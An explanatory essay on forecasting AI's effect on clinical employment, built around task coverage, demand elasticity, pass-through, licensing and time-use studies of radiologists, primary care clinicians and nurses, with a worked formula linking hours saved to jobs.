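# Will AI replace clinical workers? How to forecast it from tasks, demand, licensing and liability

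## The question and the ideas it rests on

Economics and law matter as much as medicine in forecasting whether artificial intelligence (AI) will reduce the number of doctors, nurses and other clinical workers or increase the amount of care they provide. The best-known forecast dates from 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told a machine-learning conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images such as X-rays. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off the cliff but has not yet looked down. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Hinton thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than humans at the same tasks within five years, or ten at most.

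Hinton's statement runs together a claim about software and a claim about jobs. He said that software would read images better than people within about five years, and that medicine would therefore no longer need the profession. The economist Joshua Gans, who heard Hinton say it, makes the same distinction. In his view, Hinton's expertise covered how well software would perform, but the advice to stop training people for the profession depended on many things outside it.

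The advice made some sense because training in radiology often takes five or six years, so a doctor who started in 2016 would have finished at about the time Hinton expected software to outperform radiologists. But better software would eliminate the need for radiologists only if reading images is most of what they do, the number of images stays roughly the same, and hospitals, regulators and insurers accept readings that no doctor has signed.

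Hinton has since narrowed the claim. In 2025 he told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He has also said his timing was off by a factor of about three, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*. That would move the date from 2021 to about 2031. The United States has about 10 per cent more active radiologists than it had a decade ago.

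### Tasks and bundles

A *task* is one piece of work with its own result, such as measuring a nodule on a chest scan. A *task bundle* is the set of tasks that one worker performs as a single job. Diagnosis is only part of a radiologist's bundle. Gans notes that it takes about a third of radiologists' time, and that much of the rest goes to overseeing examinations, explaining results to the treating doctor, teaching trainees and checking whether the right scan has been ordered.

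A *strong bundle* is a set of tasks that is hard to split between workers or machines. An interventional radiologist, for example, steers a catheter through a blood vessel while watching live images of it, and having somebody else watch the images would be awkward and perhaps dangerous. Eye screening is a *weak bundle* because a nurse can photograph the eye in one town and a specialist can read the photograph in another.

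Software can therefore take over a whole task without eliminating the job, but that doesn't mean the job will last. *Artificial intelligence in genomic medicine* forecasts that the individual tasks AI performs will gradually combine and displace clinicians from a growing number of non-physical roles, with surgeons following years later, if at all.

### Price and demand

The *price* of a service is what somebody pays for it, but in health care that person is often not the one who decides whether the service is used. Suppose a clinic charges $150 for a visit, with the insurer paying $125 and the patient $25. If AI lowers the clinic's costs and the charge drops to $120, but the patient still pays $25, the patient has no new reason to come. Waiting and travelling also discourage visits as a price does, and for many insured patients they matter more than the fee.

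*Elasticity of demand* is the percentage rise in use when the price falls by one per cent, written here as a positive number. If the price of an MRI scan falls by 10 per cent and doctors order 2 per cent more scans, the elasticity is 0.2. If they order 15 per cent more, it is 1.5.

*Induced demand* is the extra use of a service that results when it becomes cheaper, faster or easier to get. For instance, the neuroradiologist Jens Fiehler observes in *Jevons Paradox* (2026) that emergency physicians feel more comfortable ordering a CT scan when the result comes back sooner.

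*Supplier-induced demand* sounds similar but has a different cause: a provider recommends more care than a fully informed patient would choose. A surgeon who is paid per operation might recommend one to a patient who would do as well with physiotherapy. The two are hard to tell apart. Fiehler cites a single-hospital study that found more gallbladder removals with doubtful or no justification after keyhole surgery was introduced. The easier operation may have made patients more willing to accept surgery, or surgeons more willing to suggest it. Both create work for clinicians, but patients' willingness depends on the burdens they face, while supplier-induced demand depends on how surgeons are paid.

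Patients may use more care even if its price doesn't fall. Where care is *rationed*, demand at the current price already exceeds what clinicians can supply, so patients wait or go without. A dermatology clinic with a four-month waiting list can keep its fees the same and still fill any hours that AI frees.

The *Jevons paradox* is named after the English economist William Stanley Jevons, who noticed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines became more efficient. Steam power became cheaper, and its new uses consumed more coal than the better engines saved. The usual medical example is cataract surgery, which came to need less of the surgeon's effort and then reached more patients. But if the time per operation falls by half, the number of operations must more than double for surgeons' total hours to rise. Even a 60 per cent increase in operations, which would be large, would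 leave surgeons working a fifth fewer hours.

Discussions of AI in medicine often count scans or operations when they should count clinicians' hours. In *AI‐assisted automation will reduce the need for medical physics trainees*, Xia and McMillan debate this issue for medical physicists, who help to plan and check radiotherapy. Xia objects that in Jevons's story coal use rebounded, while mining jobs fell as output per worker climbed. This oversimplifies the history, since employment in British mines kept growing until about 1920, but the warning holds. The clinical counterpart of coal is the clinician's hour, and the number of scans can rise sharply while the hours spent on them fall. Xia adds that software which outlines tumours faster does not produce more cancer patients, so some specialties may have little untapped demand.

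The *lump-of-labour fallacy* is the belief that there is a fixed amount of work, so any work a machine does is lost to people. In medicine, it means assuming that if AI does a third of the work, two thirds will be left for humans. Nitzan Anav, a doctor at the Israeli health fund Maccabi, gives a counterexample in The Jerusalem Post's *AI will not replace the doctor*: software that continuously checks every patient's record for missed preventive care would add a service that public systems cannot now provide to millions of people because doctors lack the time. The amount of work is not fixed for every service, but it is nearly fixed for some, such as treating broken hips, because reading X-rays faster does not cause more fractures.

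### Permission to do the work

A *licence* is government permission to practise a profession, and practising without one is generally an offence. In the United States each state issues its own, so a doctor licensed only in Ohio ordinarily cannot treat a patient in Texas by video. *Scope of practice* means the services a licensed profession may legally perform and the supervision, if any, that it needs. Nurse practitioners, who are nurses with graduate clinical training, may diagnose and prescribe independently in some states but need a doctor's supervision or a written agreement with a doctor in others.

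Software raises the same question of who must approve what. *Assistive AI* produces output that a clinician has to review and sign. Rad AI's software, for example, writes the conclusions section of a radiology report for the radiologist to approve, and the company's co-founder told Quiroz-Gutierrez that it saves close to an hour a shift. *Autonomous AI* produces output that takes effect without such review. The standard example is IDx-DR, which the US Food and Drug Administration approved in 2018 to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Balkinization's *Four Roles for Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes how it works. An operator with minimal training photographs the patient's eye, one algorithm checks the image quality, and another decides whether the disease is more than mild and the patient needs further care. A family doctor's practice can then screen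 patients who would otherwise have needed an ophthalmologist.

The same product may be autonomous in one task and assistive in another, but it cannot be both at once in the same task, as The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) points out. This distinction matters for staffing because assistive AI still requires some of a clinician's time in every case, however good the software becomes, while autonomous AI can reduce that time to zero. Doctors' organisations clearly prefer assistive AI. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Axios for *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians "have to be in the loop".

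### Khullar's case for a larger workforce

The most prominent recent argument against Hinton's conclusion came from Dhruv Khullar, a New York hospital doctor who also studies health policy at Weill Cornell Medicine. In a Perspective in The New England Journal of Medicine on 29 August 2026, Khullar accepts that clinical roles will change and that AI could replace some kinds of health care job. But he argues that AI agents, systems that carry out work with some independence, could enlarge the clinical workforce in the long run. Weill Cornell Medicine's *How Will AI Impact the Future of the Clinical Workforce?* gives three reasons for his view.

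One idea is the Jevons paradox, in which making something more efficient increases its total use. Khullar points to cataract surgery and joint replacement, which both became more efficient and reached more patients. He reasons that AI could do the same for other services, especially if its makers price it near marginal cost (the cost of serving one more patient) and it lowers the overall cost of care. Neither condition is certain. A hospital might keep the saving, and an insured patient might never see it. The surgical examples are good evidence that use can grow, but weaker evidence about jobs, because more operations do not necessarily require more surgeons.

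Khullar also cites the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistaken assumption that there is a fixed amount of work to do. AI may create new treatments, ways of delivering care and specialties, and these would need people. Losing a task to AI therefore does not necessarily mean losing a job, but the argument includes no estimate of how much new work will appear or how much of it AI itself will do.

The last idea is O-ring theory, named after the faulty seals that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. When a result depends on many linked steps, one failure can ruin it, so doing each step well is worth more when the others go well. Treating a patient involves many such steps, from reading the test results to agreeing on a plan the patient will follow. If AI makes some of the steps more reliable, the steps that people still do may become more valuable. This holds as long as people do those steps better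 than AI would. If people become more likely to make errors, the same theory is a reason to replace them.

In JAMA the same month, the physician Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors, two of them with business interests in medical AI, argued the opposite in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* They think AI alone is likely to outperform both doctors and doctors using AI in cognitive work. They expect it to be ready for such work in "some, maybe many, workflows by 2030", as Southwick reports in *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026).

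### Three outcomes that forecasts confuse

Much of the disagreement comes from people using "replace" for different events. The mildest is that AI automates tasks. For example, software can write the last section of a radiologist's report while the radiologist stays employed. Hinton's narrowed claim, which covers only image analysis, is about this kind of replacement.

A fall in headcount is a different event, in which fewer people hold the job than before. AI can cause it, but so can a hospital closure or a cut in training places. If medical schools had followed Hinton's advice, the number of radiologists would eventually have dropped for lack of trainees, and his prediction would have appeared correct. A radiologist who spoke to Quiroz-Gutierrez now has a similar worry, that talk of replacement will put students off a specialty already short of staff.

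*Displacement* means fewer clinical jobs than there would have been without AI, whether or not headcount falls. Suppose a health system employs 100 nurses, and an ageing population would have raised that to 125 in ten years. If the system employs only 110 because of AI, headcount has grown by 10 and displacement is 15, even though nobody has lost a job. *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* forecasts this pattern using a model based on radiologists' tasks. In its forecast, the need for radiologists keeps growing over five years, but more slowly than it would have without AI.

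On this reading, a rise in the number of radiologists since 2016 counts against a forecast of falling headcount but doesn't show whether AI has displaced any jobs. Khullar's prediction of a growing workforce could likewise come true because of an ageing population alone, even if AI were removing jobs. Forecasts also depend on which jobs they count. Wachter, in *Will The AI Jobpocalypse Hit Healthcare?*, predicts that AI will eliminate hundreds of thousands of jobs in American health care, but few among doctors, nurses and allied health professionals in the next decade.

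A forecaster needs several quantities to tell these outcomes apart. Task coverage (*c*) is the share of an occupation's working time spent on tasks that AI can do acceptably in real clinical conditions. The handover share (*a*) is the part of that covered work that goes to AI. It depends first on how strong the task bundle is, and licensing, liability and payment rules can hold it well below what the technology would allow. Time saving (*r*) is the fraction of clinician time saved on the work handed over, after subtracting the time spent checking the AI. The product of these three is the hours saved per service (*m*). Payment rules also help set the pass-through (φ), the share of a cost saving that reaches whoever decides how much care is used. The effect on use also depends on the labour share of price (λ), which is the part of the price that pays for the clinician's time, and on the elasticity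 of demand (ε). Outside growth (*D*) is the growth in demand that would have happened without AI. The 125 nurses in the example above correspond to a *D* of 1.25.

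## The calculation that turns hours saved into jobs

The number of clinicians a health system employs depends on how many services it provides, how much clinician time each service takes and how long each clinician works:

jobs = services × clinician hours per service ÷ hours per worker

Suppose a group of clinics provides 320,000 visits a year and each visit takes half an hour of a clinician's time. The clinics need 160,000 clinician hours. If each clinician spends 1,600 hours a year with patients, they need 100 clinicians. AI shortens visits, which lowers the number of clinicians needed, but it may also make visits cheaper and so attract more patients, which raises it.

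### From minutes saved to jobs

The share of hours saved per service (*m*) is the product of task coverage (*c*), the handover share (*a*) and the time saving (*r*), so *m* = *c* × *a* × *r*. Suppose AI can do tasks that fill 15 minutes of a 30-minute visit (*c* = 0.5). The clinics hand over 12 of those 15 minutes (*a* = 0.8), and AI saves half of the 12 after counting the time the clinician spends checking its work (*r* = 0.5). The visit now takes 24 minutes, so *m* = 0.20. Rad AI's co-founder claims that its report-writing software saves an hour a shift, which would be an *m* of about 0.12 in an eight-hour shift. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) uses a similar product for a whole economy, estimating AI's effect on national output from the fraction of tasks it affects and the average cost saving on those tasks.

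If the clinics still provide 320,000 visits, 80 clinicians can now do the work of 100. But the number of visits depends partly on the price. Say a visit costs $150 and half of that pays for the clinician's time (λ = 0.5). Saving a fifth of that time (m = 0.2) cuts the cost by $15, or 10 per cent of the price. In general, the cost falls by a fraction λm. The clinics may keep some of the saving, and the company that sells the AI may charge for some of it. If a share φ of the saving is passed on, the price falls by a fraction φλm. With full pass-through (φ = 1), the visit costs $135.

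The elasticity of demand, ε, determines how many extra visits the lower price brings. If ε is 0.2, a common estimate for medical care, a 10 per cent price cut brings roughly 2 per cent more visits. Elasticity describes small changes, so a forecaster has to treat a large price cut as a series of small ones, which multiplies visits by (1 − φλm)^(−ε). Here that factor is 0.9^(−0.2), or about 1.021. The clinics then provide about 326,800 visits at 24 minutes each, which takes just under 82 clinicians.

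Demand may also grow for reasons unrelated to AI, and outside growth (*D*) multiplies the result:

jobs after ÷ jobs before = D × (1 − m) × (1 − φλm)^(−ε)

With no outside growth (D = 1), the ratio in the example is about 0.82. If ageing raises demand by a quarter (D = 1.25), the ratio is about 1.02, and the clinics grow from 100 people to 102. Without AI they would have employed 125, so AI has removed 23 jobs, or about 18 per cent of those that would have existed. That percentage is the same however fast the population ages, because *D* multiplies the forecasts with and without AI equally. Outside growth of 2 per cent a year for a decade would leave the headcount almost unchanged despite this displacement.

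The hourly wage and the hours per worker both stay constant in this calculation. If hours could fall instead, all 100 clinicians in the example could keep their jobs by working 18 per cent fewer hours, or about 33 hours a week instead of 40. At the same hourly wage they would also earn 18 per cent less, so the choice between shorter weeks and fewer people would probably be contentious.

### How elastic demand has to be

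The break-even elasticity is the value of ε at which the extra visits exactly replace the hours saved. To find it, leave out outside growth and set the ratio to one:

(1 − m) × (1 − φλm)^(−ε) = 1

Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for ε gives:

break-even ε = ln(1 − m) ÷ ln(1 − φλm)

When *x* is small, ln(1 − *x*) is close to −*x*, so for small savings the break-even is about *m* ÷ (φλ*m*), which simplifies to 1 ÷ (φλ). In the example, this approximation gives 2, and the exact figure is ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.9, or about 2.1. The break-even is above 1 because the clinics need 25 per cent more visits to keep everybody busy when each visit is a fifth shorter, and a price cut of 10 per cent has to bring those visits in.

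Many people who write about AI and jobs use a simpler rule, that jobs survive if elasticity exceeds one. In the formula this is true only when φλ equals one, so that the two logarithms are the same. Clinician time must then be the whole price, and the whole saving must reach whoever decides how much care to use. The break-even is higher in every other case:

| Hours saved (*m*) | φλ = 1 | φλ = 0.5 | φλ = 0.25 |
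|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 4.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 5.2 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 7.2 |

The last column describes a service in which clinician time makes up half the price and the provider passes on half the saving. If none of the saving reaches the person deciding whether to use the service (φ = 0), their price doesn't change, and no elasticity is high enough to offset the hours saved. This is the case for the insured patient whose $25 share stays the same.

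Clinician time is usually only part of the price of medical care. Medicare, the US federal insurance programme for older people, pays physicians a fee that is a weighted sum of clinician work, practice expenses and malpractice insurance, as KFF's *What to Know About How Medicare Pays Physicians* explains. Only the clinician-work part shrinks when a visit takes less of the doctor's time. The clinician's share is smaller still if the relevant price is the whole cost of an illness. Gottlieb, Polyakova and colleagues (2025), in *The Earnings and Labor Supply of U.S. Physicians*, combined tax data with Medicare billing records and found that physicians' earnings make up 8.6 per cent of national health spending. With a λ of 0.086 and a time saving of a fifth, the break-even elasticity is about 13. The 8.6 per cent share is an average over all care, including drugs and nursing homes, so it is too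 low for an office visit. It is more realistic for an insurer deciding whether to cover more hospital treatment, because a faster doctor barely changes the cost of a week in hospital.

### Where the rule of one comes from

The rule comes from the work of James Bessen, an economist at Boston University. His *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019) asks why American textile, steel and car factories added workers for decades while machines made each worker far more productive, and then cut jobs. In its model, the price of cloth is the wage divided by output per worker, and the number of jobs is the demand for cloth divided by output per worker. When output per worker rises by 1 per cent, the price falls by 1 per cent, demand rises by ε per cent, and jobs change by ε − 1 per cent, so jobs increase if the elasticity ε is above one. The model assumes that labour is the only cost and that competition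 forces factories to pass on every saving, so φλ equals one.

The model closely fits the record of the industries Bessen studied. Labour productivity in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, while Americans' consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so making all of it in American mills would have taken roughly three times as many hours of work. Later, demand grew more slowly than productivity. Bessen's rough estimates of elasticity fall from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars. The broadwoven textile industry went from over 300,000 production workers in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, partly because of foreign trade.

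People buy the most valuable uses of a product first, so demand tends to respond less to price as the product gets cheaper. Bessen points out in *Automation and jobs* that the average adult in the early nineteenth century had one set of clothing, so cheaper cloth met a large unmet need. By the middle of the twentieth century most people had full closets, and further price cuts led them to buy only a little more cloth, for uses such as curtains. Demand for a medical service can follow the same path. Doctors might first order an expensive scan for suspected tumours, then for persistent headaches as it became cheaper, and eventually run out of patients for whom it is useful. A forecaster therefore needs the elasticity at today's price and should expect it to fall as AI makes the service cheaper.

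Bessen also concludes that elasticity decides whether jobs grow or shrink, and that faster automation only brings the result sooner. This holds only if labour is the whole price. Suppose φλ is 0.5 and ε is 2.2, which is more elastic than most medical care. Saving a fifth of the hours then raises the number of jobs by about 1 per cent, but saving half lowers it by about 6 per cent. As AI takes over more of the hours, the price approaches a floor set by rent, equipment and insurance, which limits how much demand can rise, while the clinician hours needed for each treatment keep falling. If AI did all the work, no amount of demand would create a clinical job. Bessen accepts this for occupations that machines take over entirely, but in 2019 expected few such cases within ten or twenty years. Of 271 occupations in the 1950 census, automation had largely eliminated only one, elevator operators.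 That record is a good reason to expect partial automation, though it comes from machines much less capable than the AI of 2026.

A 2026 essay co-written by the University of Chicago economist Alex Imas, *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, applies the same reasoning to AI. In its example, ten workers each make one calculator a day until technology lets each of them make ten. The firm fires nine workers if consumers still want about ten calculators a day at the lower price, and hires if they want far more than a hundred. The essay gives an elasticity of one as the dividing line, which again fits a firm whose only cost is labour. If wages were half the cost of a calculator, the price would fall by 45 per cent instead of 90, and the break-even elasticity would be about 3.9. The essay adds that the number of tasks in a job matters too. A firm has more reason to automate the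 last task in a job than one task out of twenty, because only the last one lets it save the whole wage. In the formula, this affects the handover share.

*Displacement Is Endogenous* (October 2026) simulates a labour market in which AI workers apply for jobs alongside people. It also suggests that a demand elasticity slightly above one isn't enough to prevent large job losses. Unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points with an elasticity of 1.5, but by only 0.7 with an elasticity of 4. AI ended up doing about a third of the work in either case. Firms grew and put the AI into new positions when demand was more elastic, but used it in place of people when demand was less elastic. Even at an elasticity of 1.5, reduced hiring accounted for more of the job losses than dismissals did. A health system could lose clinical jobs in the same way, by leaving posts empty when people retire.

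In *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) argues from demand that no AI tool is good or bad for workers in itself. Fertiliser, on this argument, takes over none of a farm worker's tasks but still reduces the need for farm labour, because it raises yields and people eat little more when food gets cheaper. The formula partly supports Tadepalli's broader conclusion. Software that helps a nurse finish a fifth sooner has the same *m* as software that does a fifth of the nurse's work alone, and so the same effect on jobs. But the type of tool limits how large *m* can become. Assistive AI needs checking, which keeps its savings below the level at which even very elastic demand fails to protect jobs.

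How easily a tool can substitute for a person also affects *m*. In *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, Steele and Cruz (2026) work through an example in which analysts use software to produce reports, and the software becomes twice as effective. If software and analysts' hours are hard to substitute for each other, the same analysts produce 33 per cent more reports, so each report takes 25 per cent fewer hours. If they are easy to substitute, output rises by 48 per cent and hours per report fall by about a third. Steele and Cruz conclude that the Jevons paradox predicts more jobs in an occupation when demand is elastic and technology is a poor substitute for the worker. Both conditions have to hold, and strong bundles help only with the second.

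### When patients are already waiting

The price term matters only if price limits the use of care. Where care is rationed, a forecaster should start with the backlog instead. Suppose a health system would need 115 clinicians to treat everyone who wants care at the current price, but has only 100, so 15 clinicians' worth of care goes undelivered. If AI saves 10 per cent of the time per service, the system needs 103.5 clinicians to meet the same demand. That is still more than the 100 it has, so nobody loses a job, and the unmet need shrinks from 15 clinicians' worth of care to about 4.

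With a 20 per cent saving, the work needs only 92 clinicians (115 × 0.8), eight fewer than the system has. Patients receive 15 per cent more care than before from 8 per cent fewer people. AI reduces waiting at any saving, but it reduces employment only when the saving exceeds about 13 per cent, the point at which 100 clinicians can just meet the demand. The backlog works in the formula as outside growth does (1.15 × 0.8 = 0.92), except that employment cannot rise above the number of clinicians available.

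American radiology has such a backlog. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* reports a persistent shortage of radiologists and waits of more than a month at some hospitals and imaging centres. Modest time savings are unlikely to eliminate radiologists' jobs while the backlog lasts.

Shorter waits may increase demand by bringing in people who had given up on getting an appointment or whose doctors had stopped referring them. In the example, demand would have to rise by about 9 per cent, from 115 clinicians' worth of care to 125, for a 20 per cent saving to eliminate no jobs. The 10 per cent saving eliminates no current jobs, but it reduces the number of clinicians needed from 115 to about 104. If medical schools would have filled the vacancies within a few years, AI has displaced about 11 future jobs, which a count of layoffs would miss.

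### What the calculation leaves out

Wages change when machines take over part of a group's work. *Tasks At Work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) compared 500 groups of American workers, defined by traits such as education, age and sex, between 1980 and 2016. When a group lost 10 per cent of its tasks to automation, its wages fell by 12 per cent relative to other groups, and its hours worked per person fell by 8.2 per cent. Clinicians may fare better because licensing limits how many people can compete with them. Lower wages would make care cheaper, but this barely helps employment when demand is inelastic. If clinicians' wages in the main example fell by 10 per cent, the ratio of jobs would rise only from 0.817 to 0.824. The loss would mainly be lower pay, which a headcount forecast misses.

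Saved time can also improve care. A doctor who gets six minutes back may spend them with the same patient, in which case the visit is no shorter and *m* is zero. Better or quicker care can also increase use without a price cut, as faster CT results do, but use must rise by 25 per cent to offset a 20 per cent saving and keep employment the same. Better care can also reduce the need for other care, as drugs for stomach ulcers did for ulcer surgery. Tadepalli gives a parallel from banking, where cash machines took over part of the teller's job but helped teller employment because banks opened more branches. Mobile banking on the iPhone then reduced the need for branches.

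AI can also lower costs other than clinicians' time. If it made billing, scheduling and every other part of the $150 visit a fifth cheaper too, the price would fall by 20 per cent and the break-even elasticity would return to one. Administrative savings help clinical employment by attracting patients without taking any hours from clinicians, but only if providers pass the savings on. Wachter's forecast of heavy job losses outside the clinical professions implies savings of this kind.

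New kinds of service are harder to include, because a service that doesn't exist has no current price or number of users. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) models the whole economy. In all five versions of the model that the paper reports, AI has reduced work on existing products and added work on new activities fifteen years after it arrives. A forecast that counts only today's visits and scans includes the reduction but leaves out the added work. The formula therefore underestimates clinical jobs as a whole, although AI may do much of the new work itself. Acemoglu and colleagues found that groups with 10 per cent more new tasks worked 26 per cent more hours per person, so the missing term could be large.

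Rising incomes also increase demand for care, and a forecaster should include this effect in *D*. In *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) note that health care spending tends to grow faster than household income, and they expect productivity gains elsewhere in the economy to create health care jobs. The income effect is easy to confuse with the price elasticity that matters for the break-even, but people may buy much more care as they get richer and hardly any more when a visit gets cheaper. If AI makes the rest of the economy richer, it will also raise *D*, and the forecaster can no longer treat outside growth as separate from displacement.

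The same review points out that most models of automation compare the labour market before and after a change and skip the years in between. Likewise, the formula gives the number of clinicians a health system would need once use, prices and staffing had settled, but not how long that would take. In medicine the transition can be long, because a doctor who starts training now will not practise independently until the mid-2030s.

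## How much of the job AI can do

To estimate task coverage (*c*), a forecaster lists an occupation's tasks and finds out what share of the working day each one takes. The forecaster then estimates the share of each task's cases that AI handles acceptably, from zero to one, multiplies it by the task's share of the day, and adds up the results to get *c*. If writing notes takes 30 per cent of a doctor's day and software handles four in five notes acceptably, that task adds 0.24 to *c*.

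The hard part is deciding what counts as acceptable. The safest rule is to count a case only if somebody has shown that AI handles it in ordinary care, with unselected patients, at a hospital that did not supply the training data. Legal or insurance barriers to using the software shouldn't lower the handover share (*a*), because the formula would then count them twice.

### Where the day goes

The claim that radiologists spend only about a third of their time reading images comes from a Vancouver study, *The Evolving Role of the Radiologist* (Dhanoa, Dhesi and colleagues, 2013), in which an observer followed 14 staff radiologists at three hospitals in the autumn of 2012. They spent 36.4 per cent of their time interpreting images. According to *Radiologists spend only a third of their time reading images* (Yee, 2013), they spent another 12.7 per cent setting protocols for scans, 7.1 per cent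 on personal time, and 43.8 per cent on other work such as supervising examinations, teaching, meetings and advising other doctors.

In Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, Deena Mousa uses the 36 per cent figure to argue that AI replaces only a small share of the job. A reader objected in the comments that much of the remaining time goes on teaching and procedures, which many radiologists don't do, and that meals shouldn't count as work. The objection is fair, and the share can be recomputed without these activities. Image-guided procedures took 10.9 per cent of the time, according to Health Imaging's *Noninterpretative duties gobble more than half of the work day*, even though the study excluded interventional radiologists. Teaching took at most about 15 per cent, which is what remains after subtracting the 36 per cent, procedures, meals and the 17.8 per cent that the reader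 counted as talking to colleagues.

| Working time counted | Share spent interpreting images |
|---|---|
| Everything the observer recorded | 36% |
| Without personal time | 39% |
| Without personal time or procedures | 44% |
| Without personal time, procedures or teaching | up to 54% |

A calculation of how much of a radiologist's job AI can do should always exclude breaks. It should exclude procedures and teaching only if the forecast is about radiologists who do neither. A forecast for the whole profession has to include them, because hospitals employ people to do that work too.

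Newer studies find that radiologists spend about half their time reading images. Long and Sereni, in *Quantification of Non-Relative Value Unit ("non-RVU") Generating Activities Performed by Academic Radiologists*, timed 16 radiologists at a Massachusetts teaching hospital for 100 hours in late 2023. Work that earns billing credit, which is mostly but not only reading, took 54 per cent of their time, and computer problems took 11 per cent. Radiology Business' *Image interpretation vs. workflow interruption* reports that interpretation took 52 per cent of radiologists' time at a children's hospital in Ohio.

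The exact share of time spent on a task may have only a small effect on a forecast. In *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist, assumes that performing and interpreting studies, including procedures, takes 66.7 per cent of the day, and forecasts that AI will cut radiologists' hours by 33 per cent in five years. Raising the share to 80 per cent increases the cut only to 35 per cent. But the forecast ranges from 14 to 49 per cent depending on how well each kind of software works, and for several kinds Langlotz found no published measurements and relied on judgment. Forecasters would therefore do better to look for evidence about the software than to refine the time shares.

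Deeds, Hagan and colleagues (2025) observed by video 23 primary care doctors and nurse practitioners at US veterans' clinics, through 211 visits in 39 half-day sessions (*Electronic Health Record Time Allocation Among Primary Care Clinicians*). Clinicians spent 35 per cent of each in-person visit working in the records system, and another 54 minutes per session in it between visits. Their figures imply about 55 minutes of note-writing in a four-hour session, or 23 per cent of the time. Software that writes notes from the conversation could in principle do all of this note-writing.

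However, about 21 of those minutes fall during visits, and the observers counted any typing as records work even if the clinician was listening to the patient at the same time. Removing that typing would not shorten the conversation. The 34 minutes between visits, 14 per cent of the session, are a safer estimate of the time that software could free. The clinicians also reported 2.4 hours of administrative work a day outside their sessions, so a forecast that covers only clinic hours leaves out some of the work that AI could do most easily.

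The share of the job that the same software can do varies widely between specialties. *National Comparison of Ambulatory Physician Electronic Health Record Use Across Specialties* found that American infectious disease doctors spent 8.4 hours in the records system for every eight hours of scheduled appointments, while anaesthesiologists spent 2.5.

Nurses' work is harder to measure because researchers disagree about what counts as care. Ivziku, Vollero and colleagues (2026), in *How Is Registered Nursing Time Used?*, observed nurses on 13 wards in five Italian teaching hospitals and classed 45 per cent of their time as direct care. They cite an American study of 767 nurses in which direct care took 19 per cent and documentation 35 per cent. A forecaster using the American figures would conclude that software could cover up to a third of a ward nurse's job, but the Italian categories don't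 separate out documentation. Time shares therefore matter for nurses, and they should come from the country and kind of ward being forecast.

### Why product counts and test scores run too high

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) listed 1,614 AI-enabled medical devices in September 2026, about three quarters of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The agency authorised 335 in 2025, compared with 42 in the two decades to 2015. These counts are a poor measure of how much of a radiologist's work AI can do, because most radiology products look for one finding in one kind of image. A hospital might need one product for lung nodules, another for rib fractures, and dozens more to cover a modest part of what a radiologist sees in a day. Mousa reports that stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60 per cent of the products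 but only a minority of American scans. Few products cover spine or thyroid imaging, partly because developers need many labelled examples of a scan to train a model.

Products also tend to do worse on images from hospitals that did not supply their training data, where the scanners and record-keeping differ. Accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points. Among the models for which developers reported the number of test sites in 2024, 38 per cent had been tested at only one hospital. The test images are often easy, too, because developers leave out blurred pictures and cases on which experts disagree. A radiologist told Mousa about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding.

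Some products are designed to do only part of a task. IDx-DR, an autonomous eye-screening system, accepts only adults with no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and it refers patients to an eye specialist if the photograph is poor. A forecaster should therefore count the patients it accepts, who may be far fewer than those who need screening.

Mammography shows how far a trial result can be from clinical practice. In trials in the 1990s, radiologists who used early detection software read mammograms more accurately than those who didn't. The FDA approved the software in 1998, Medicare began paying extra for it in 2001, and by 2010 American doctors used it on about 74 per cent of mammograms. But researchers who examined 430,000 mammograms from 43 community clinics found that doctors at the seven clinics with the software ordered 20 per cent more biopsies and detected no more cancer. Medicare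 stopped the extra payment in 2018.

Doctors' own behaviour was part of the problem. In a 2004 trial, specialists using the software found barely half of the cancers, while a separate group found 68 per cent in the same films without it. Many seemed to assume that a film was clean if the software marked nothing. That software was far weaker than the AI of 2026, so the trial is little guide to how well current models read films, but it is still a good reason to distrust coverage estimates from laboratory comparisons. Laboratory results can also mislead about people. Among 27 mammographers, accuracy on a test set had almost no correlation with accuracy on real patients.

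Evidence from real use is scarce. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) reports a search of trial registries and publications for every AI device the FDA had authorised by December 2025. Only 34 had a registered prospective trial (one that enrols patients and follows them forward), and three had results on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. In radiology, only 3 of 1,059 devices had a registered trial, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*. A device without a registered trial may still work well, so a forecaster who counted only those 3 would set coverage too low, while one who counted all 1,059 would be guessing that the rest work.

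### What general models have changed

General multimodal models, which take in images and text and answer open questions, weaken the argument that AI is limited to single findings. One such model can in principle describe a whole scan and also read the patient's notes and test results. Another reader at Works in Progress expects their broad training to help them work in unfamiliar hospitals, which would remove a second limit on coverage. These models are only beginning to reach the FDA's list. A review of 1,016 authorisations up to December 2024 found no large language models, but in 2026 the FDA cleared a triage product from Aidoc that uses a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many purposes.

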